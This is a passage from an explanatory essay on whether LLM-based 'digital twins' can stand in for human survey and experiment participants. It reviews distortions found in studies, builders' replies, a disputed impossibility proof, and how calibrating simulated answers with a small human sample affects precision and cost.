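*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* identifies five distortions, all in exploratory analyses. First, the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they simulated (0.252). The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of the demographic twins (0.132).

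The distances are weaker evidence than they look, because people's answers contain some randomness that no twin can predict. This adds to the distance between a person and even a very good twin, but it affects the distance between two sets of answers from the same model less. The reduced variation and the tiny gain in accuracy are better evidence that the twins made little use of what they knew about each person.

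The third distortion is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits. The models' training data may contain less text by and about other groups. People with moderate views may also be easier to predict because they choose fewer extreme answers, so predictions near the middle of the scale are closer to the truth.

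Fourth, the twins tended towards particular opinions. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the project, reports that richer descriptions of people can make simulated answers more progressive.

The fifth distortion is that the twins are too rational and know too much. In the study of hidden fees, for example, they knew much more about the fees than people did. This matters most for consumer choices, where companies often want to know how people depart from careful calculation.

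### Decoys and defaults

One such departure is the attraction effect, in which people are more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version is offered beside it. The human participants showed this effect, but their twins didn't. A shop that tested such a decoy on twins would wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect what customers choose.

Neither the twins nor the human participants showed the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option. The paper also counts the twins' failure to show it as a sign of excessive rationality, even though the twins matched the humans.

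The twins also differed from people on the default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option one gets by doing nothing. In one test, participants had either a green energy plan or another plan by default and could switch. The people kept their default more often than an indifferent chooser would, but the twins showed no effect. In a second test, which used the organ donation scenario from Johnson and Goldstein's well-known 2003 paper, the twins showed a strong default effect and the people showed none.

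Someone who tested the twins only on organ donation and compared them with the published result would have concluded that they reproduce default effects. That conclusion would have been wrong about green energy, and about how these participants respond to the organ donation scenario. Besides contamination, then, testing on famous experiments has a second problem, which is that the published result may not hold for the people the model is meant to simulate. Rewording the experiment doesn't solve this. The solution is to run it on people and their twins at the same time, as the Columbia researchers did.

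The same thing happened with misinformation. Earlier research had found that reminding people to think about accuracy makes them share fewer false headlines. The reminder had the effect on the twins that this research would predict, but no reliable effect on the people.

Expert judgement doesn't seem to be a good substitute for such tests. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both people and twins. The average effect on people was consistent with the predictions in all five, but the average effect on twins was outside the predicted range in three.

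### Newer models and better profiles

Because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, the researchers repeated the simulations with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did significantly better overall. The best result came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752. Centaur was more accurate than plain Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1.

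Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the newest models. For the rewritten version of their paper, Park and colleagues ran their interview-based twins on Claude Opus 5.5, and the twins were right 69.4% of the time on the General Social Survey. Two years earlier, twins run on GPT-4o were right 68.85% of the time. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but the figures don't suggest that better models predict people's answers from interviews much more accurately.

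Condensing a person's survey answers into a structured profile helps a little. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) tested profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. With 100 people and two small GPT-5.4 models, the profiles raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the section on values, and most of it was on questions about whether to buy products at given prices.

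The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Park and colleagues' twins scored 67.1% with only a randomly chosen fifth of each interview. When Zhang and Ma had twins predict personality traits, the answers most closely related to those traits worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, and much better than demographics. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the same twins on any subject, because nobody can know in advance which facts will be relevant to a future question.

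Models can also fail to use information about the situation. Zhang and Ma simulated people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date or what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but their accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever information it was given.

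### Twins and reasoning fallacies

Zhang and Ma also tested the twins on classic reasoning fallacies and compared the results with those of the Twin-2K-500 participants themselves. Six models each reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects observed in people. They describe the twins as closer to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, than to human decision-makers.

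In one task, participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come up when one was more likely than the other. The best strategy is to predict the more likely outcome every time. Only 30% of people did this, while all of the twins did. In an anchoring task, participants estimated the number of countries in Africa after seeing an arbitrary number meant to sway them. The twins based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max almost completely ignored that number and gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

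In a scenario about a vaccine that can itself cause harm, about 45% of people typically refuse it. Among twins based on five models, the refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A health ministry that relied on these twins would greatly underestimate how many people would refuse. People also tend to take more risks when outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, a pattern that prospect theory was designed to explain, but the twins based on three DeepSeek models did not.

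Most of these experiments are at least as well known as the one on organ donation, so having read about an effect doesn't reliably make a twin show it. Zhang and Ma suggest that a fallacy disappears when the model can recall the right answer, as with the African countries, and is more likely to survive when the wording points towards the wrong one. In the best-known example of such wording, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

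The results show no clear trend towards more human-like reasoning in newer models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most effects (11) and Google's Gemma 4 reproduced the fewest, though both are recent.

### The builders' reply

In the rewritten version of their paper, Park and colleagues respond to the Columbia study. They accept that the distortions exist and confirm most of them in twins based only on demographics. They also show that twins based on both an interview and survey answers have smaller distortions on seven of eight measures. The typical reduction across all eight is about half. For example, the spread of the twins' answers rises from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

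The richer twins also looked more like individuals. The demographic twins gave the same answer as a model without personal information 75% of the time and matched their own counterparts 61% of the time. The richer twins matched that model 64% of the time and their counterparts 73% of the time. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in either kind of twin.

The Columbia researchers also complained that nobody could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. Park and colleagues have since removed 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview. They estimate that the interviews still contain the answers to about 10% of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%.

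Their results for the survey and for five economic games, in which participants could earn real money, are very different.

| | Correct answers on the General Social Survey | Average error in the games, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Twin based on demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Twin based on the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Twin based on interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
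| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the games, the extra information about each person again made no difference, and the same twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. The twins' choices were still too close to the ones that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values and how they see themselves, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

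Training a model on the participants' own choices reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. That answer fit the group better but did not distinguish generous participants from the rest.

The richer twins still exaggerated the effects in five experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the demographic twins. In the first version of the paper, the simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.98, but this depended heavily on one study with an implausibly large human effect of 9.45 standard deviations. In the new version, the largest human effect is 0.90 standard deviations and the correlation is 0.92. This correlation is still very uncertain because it is based on only five experiments.

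The reply only partly answers the criticism. The twins with survey data were given a person's answers to nearly all the other questions in the General Social Survey, and those questions are much closer to the ones they were tested on than a personality test is to a question about luxury goods. The Columbia twins also had plenty of information, but they had to apply it to new topics, which a general simulator must be able to do.

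Of the two groups building twins, only Park's has a large financial interest in them. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and has raised $100 million, and a fourth author holds shares in it. The group collected its data before Simile was founded but revised the paper afterwards. The Columbia researchers declare no competing interests, although a Columbia Business School initiative on AI in business paid for part of their study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The Columbia data are public, so anyone can test Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes.

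## Using simulated answers in a domain that has not been tested

Suppose a pension provider wants to know how many customers would take a lump sum instead of a monthly income. Nobody has tested a language model on that choice, but the provider knows how accurate models were on opinion surveys and gambles. To rely on a simulation, it needs either a reason to expect similar accuracy on pension choices or some human answers about them.

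Random sampling justifies applying test results to untested cases when both belong to one defined set. Manning and Horton drew their 1,500 games at random from a much larger set, so the average error on those games is a fair estimate of the average error on the rest, with a calculable margin of error. Hullman and colleagues note that this works even if the model has memorised some of the cases. Pension choices are outside the set of games, so a forecast about pensions needs a different argument.

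### Similar text and similar tasks

Schröder and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to expect accuracy to carry over to new tasks. A program that learns from examples should do well on new examples from the same source. A language model's examples are text, so it should produce plausible text when a prompt resembles its training data. This doesn't guarantee that it will answer as people would when the task is new, and researchers mostly run studies because something about them is new.

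The reworded moral scenarios tested this argument. Schröder and colleagues also cite research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. One researcher reported that models did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests. Others then changed details of the stories in these tests, such as making the containers transparent so that anyone could see inside, and the models gave absurd answers that didn't account for the changes.

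The argument shows only that success isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites, so similar wording doesn't fully determine how a model responds. GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments also counts against the argument, but only the topics of those experiments were new. The argument is stronger for a pension choice, which is a new kind of task for a model tested only on opinions.

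### A proof about learning human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a more ambitious argument. They imagine an engineer who can observe as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She wants a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do there, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the situation's description. If people might do two of ten possible things, a program that picks at random is right 20% of the time. The engineer's program only has to do slightly better than that. The margin, ε, may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast.

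The other assumptions also favour the engineer. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any present or future learning method. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and she doesn't have to find it every time.

The proof works by contradiction. It starts from a problem already known to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve the larger cases. The solver is given some data and a guarantee that either a short program can predict the data perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than chance, and must decide which is true.

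Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning human behaviour. We could run it on the data from the other problem and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it repeatedly failed, the second would be. The method would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so no such method can exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current models don't capture human behaviour even approximately. They accept that learning may be feasible in very simple situations, but extend the result to language and reasoning, because people use both in an unlimited range of situations.

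The weak point is the step in which the engineer's method receives data from the other problem. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof needs a method that can learn any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, someone who moves a chess piece nearly always follows the rules of chess. A method could learn such behaviour and still fail on the artificial data. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although they have done so for years.

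This objection seems right. Someone might still be able to repair the proof, but that would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour. Even a repaired proof would concern what happens as situations become more and more complex, and wouldn't give an error rate for any particular questionnaire. Choices between two gambles take only a few numbers to describe, and models trained on human choices predict them to within about 12 percentage points. The proof doesn't help to predict whether models could do as well with pensions.

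### What people write without being asked

The best argument for expecting simulated answers to be accurate in an untested domain is that people write about far more than researchers have studied. Novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regrets contain judgements about what makes a life desirable. A model trained on them might therefore accurately predict how people trade income against a longer life, even if no study has measured it.

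Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as the person's income and their age at death, from 60 to 90. Some versions also mentioned hardship at work. In the main analysis, 2,907 Americans made 29,748 choices between two stories, each time picking the life they would prefer for themselves.

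GPT-5.4 made the same choices after being told that it was an adult American. It answered either directly with a single letter or after reasoning. The human results were still unpublished, so the model can't have learned them from its training data.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. The model agreed with a randomly chosen person more often than that, but so would any model that always named the more popular choice, so the result doesn't show that the model knows people better than they know themselves. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time.

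Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore estimated how often the model picked the life that most people truly preferred. They also compared how much weight people and the model each gave to other features of a life relative to income. The last two rows of the table are derived from their regression results.

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person | 66% | 68% |
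| Picks the life most people prefer (estimate) | 86% | 92% |
| Weight on a longer life, relative to income | 45% too high | 127% too high |
| Weight on hardship at work, relative to income | 31% too low | 75% too high |

With direct answers, neither difference in weights was statistically significant. The model's overall value for each of the 28 stories also closely matched people's values (R² = 0.84). These are good results for a question whose answer nobody had published. However, economists have long used other methods to estimate what people would pay for a longer life, and those estimates may have been in the model's training data.

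Reasoning made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at estimating how much they value a longer life. If people considered some gain in lifespan worth a 10% higher income, the model's choices would imply that the same gain was worth roughly 14.5% without reasoning and 23% with it. A government using the model to decide how much to spend on safer roads would get very different advice depending on whether reasoning was on, and it would need human answers to tell which setting was more accurate.

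The order of the stories also affected the direct answers, in the opposite direction from its effect on people and about five times as strongly. This did little harm here because the order was random, but it could easily mislead someone who asked about a single pair.

The study covers hypothetical choices by one population, and telling the model about each respondent's circumstances and attitudes didn't meaningfully improve its predictions. It gives some reason for optimism about simulating answers on subjects that people write about at length, but less on subjects they seldom write about, such as how much yogurt they would buy if it cost 10% more.

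### Two ways to use a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of making simulated answers usable. In the first, which they call heuristic, researchers adjust the prompt, the personas or the model until the simulated answers resemble people's answers on some tested questions. They then treat the model's answers to untested questions as if they came from people.

Using simulated answers in an untested domain is safe only under two conditions. First, the model must not have seen the questions or their answers in training (contamination), which researchers can ensure by using only questions written after its training ended. Second, the model's errors must not change the quantity of interest, such as an average or a difference between groups. Researchers can't check the second condition without human answers, which the simulation is meant to replace.

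The second way is statistical calibration. Researchers ask some people the new question, measure the model's error on those same people, and subtract it from the simulated result for everyone else. In its simplest form,

corrected average = simulated average for the others + (human average − simulated average for the people asked)

Suppose the pension provider simulates 1,000 customers, and on average they have a 0.70 probability of taking the lump sum. It also asks 100 other customers, chosen at random, and 55 would take it. The simulated average for those 100 is 0.68, so the model was too high by 0.13. The corrected estimate is

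0.70 + (0.55 − 0.68) = 0.57

The estimate is higher than the 0.55 found among real customers because the simulation suggests that the 100 were slightly less keen on lump sums than customers in general. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how well the model tells customers apart. A more general version of the formula therefore gives it a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected average = 0.55 + λ × (0.70 − 0.68)

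With λ = 1 the result is again 0.57, and with λ = 0 the provider ignores the simulation.

Calibration makes the estimate right on average, however biased the simulation is, if the 100 customers are a random sample from the same population as the 1,000 and the model wasn't trained on their answers. Any single estimate can still be wrong by chance, especially with a small sample. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

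### What a hundred people are worth

The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. The best weight is

λ = r × (spread of human answers / spread of simulated answers) / (1 + n/N)

where n is the number of people asked and N the number of additional simulated people. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

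variance with people alone × (1 − r²)

At r = 0.2, the variance falls to 96% of its original value. A survey's variance is inversely proportional to its size, so a survey of 100 people is now as precise as a survey of 100/0.96, or about 104, people was before.

| Correlation | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The digital twins in the 19 new studies had an average correlation of about 0.2. If the provider's simulation had the same correlation and its answers varied as much as people's, the best weight would be about 0.18 and the corrected estimate would be 0.554. The margin of error would shrink from 9.8 percentage points to 9.6.

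Results with real data have been somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study, which used two large social surveys, found a gain of at most 14%.

Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a limit, because people answer inconsistently. If customers' answers about pensions were as unstable as people's choices between life stories, even a model that predicted everyone's true preference perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with their answers. Combining its predictions with a hundred people's answers would then give about as much precision as asking 196 people.

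### When twins can replace people

For an experiment, the correlation has to hold among people in the same condition. If a message makes everyone more generous, people and their twins may both give more after reading it, but this doesn't help predict which readers give more than others. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) calculated this correlation for 12 classic experiments in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using GPT-4.1-mini twins from the public Twin-2K-500 collection. The median was 0.028, and only two experiments had a correlation above 0.1.

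Reproducing an effect was a poor sign that the twins could reduce the number of participants needed. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes people's answers, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could replace practically no one. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' effect went in the wrong direction. Calibration could correct that error, and 100 people plus the twins would then give about as precise an estimate as 107 people alone.

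Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants when a study had recruited only 90% of its planned number. This requires an r² greater than 0.1, or a correlation above about 0.32. In 500 random draws for each experiment, the twins never made up for the missing 10% at the studies' actual sizes.

A second test should have suited the simulation better. It used a survey of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans about how they saw each other, so a person's party was directly relevant to the answers. The researchers measured how much each party overestimated the other's hostility and found a gap of 24 to 38 points. GPT-5.4's estimates were off by an average of 23 points, compared with 45 for GPT-4.1-mini, but its correlation with individual answers was only slightly higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.19. More detailed personas didn't consistently make the simulated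 results more like the human ones.

These results come from a limited set of experiments and models, and a twin built from more relevant information might do better. But they show that a newer model can get much closer to the group result and still barely reduce the number of human participants a researcher needs.

### Why a correction doesn't travel

A correction measures a model's error on one question in one population, and the error on another question may be completely different. For example, on the statements about helping others that Marraffini and colleagues tested, people averaged 3.65 and GPT-4 averaged 3.64, so the correction is +0.01. Applied to the statements about causing harm, it would raise GPT-4's score only from 2.04 to 2.05, while people averaged 3.31. The correction for harm is +1.27, which would raise GPT-4's score on helping others from 3.64 to 4.91, far above people's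 3.65.

Moving a correction to a different population is also risky. Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors on participants in the political survey and used those errors to correct predictions for people in Twin-2K-500. The corrected results were mostly close to those of the original survey, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the correction contains the original human result. Nobody had asked the second group these questions, so their true answers are unknown. When the researchers had to estimate the weight λ from small samples, the corrected estimates were often less precise than estimates from human answers alone.

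Corrections can also go out of date. Harding and colleagues point out that moral views can change quickly, as American attitudes towards gay and transgender people did in the 2000s, while a model's training data come from a fixed period. A model that was accurate last year might need a new correction this year, even for the same question.

### If people have to answer anyway

One objection is that simulation is pointless if every new domain requires human answers. Harding and colleagues argue that when a model gives an unexpected judgement about a new moral case, only asking people can settle whether the judgement reveals something about people or is a mistake. They accept that an unsurprising answer provides a little evidence, but not enough to replace an experiment. Hullman and colleagues raise a similar doubt about calibration, because a sample of human answers large enough to measure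 the model's error well may already be large enough to answer the research question.

For a single average and a correlation of 0.2, the objection is basically right. A study that needs the precision of 1,000 people would still have to recruit 960. At $5 a person, recruiting 40 fewer people saves $200, which wouldn't pay for many of the two-hour interviews used to build the twins. At a correlation of 0.5, the study would need only 750 people, which could save a lot of money in a health trial where each participant costs thousands of dollars.

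The objection is also weaker when one test covers many predictions. Suppose the provider is considering 5,000 combinations of lump sum, monthly income and retirement age. It can draw 200 at random, ask customers about those, and estimate the simulation's typical error on the other 4,800. It won't know the error for any particular untested combination, but it can decide whether the typical error is small enough for its purpose. If it only wants to choose which offers to test on customers, it may not need a correction.
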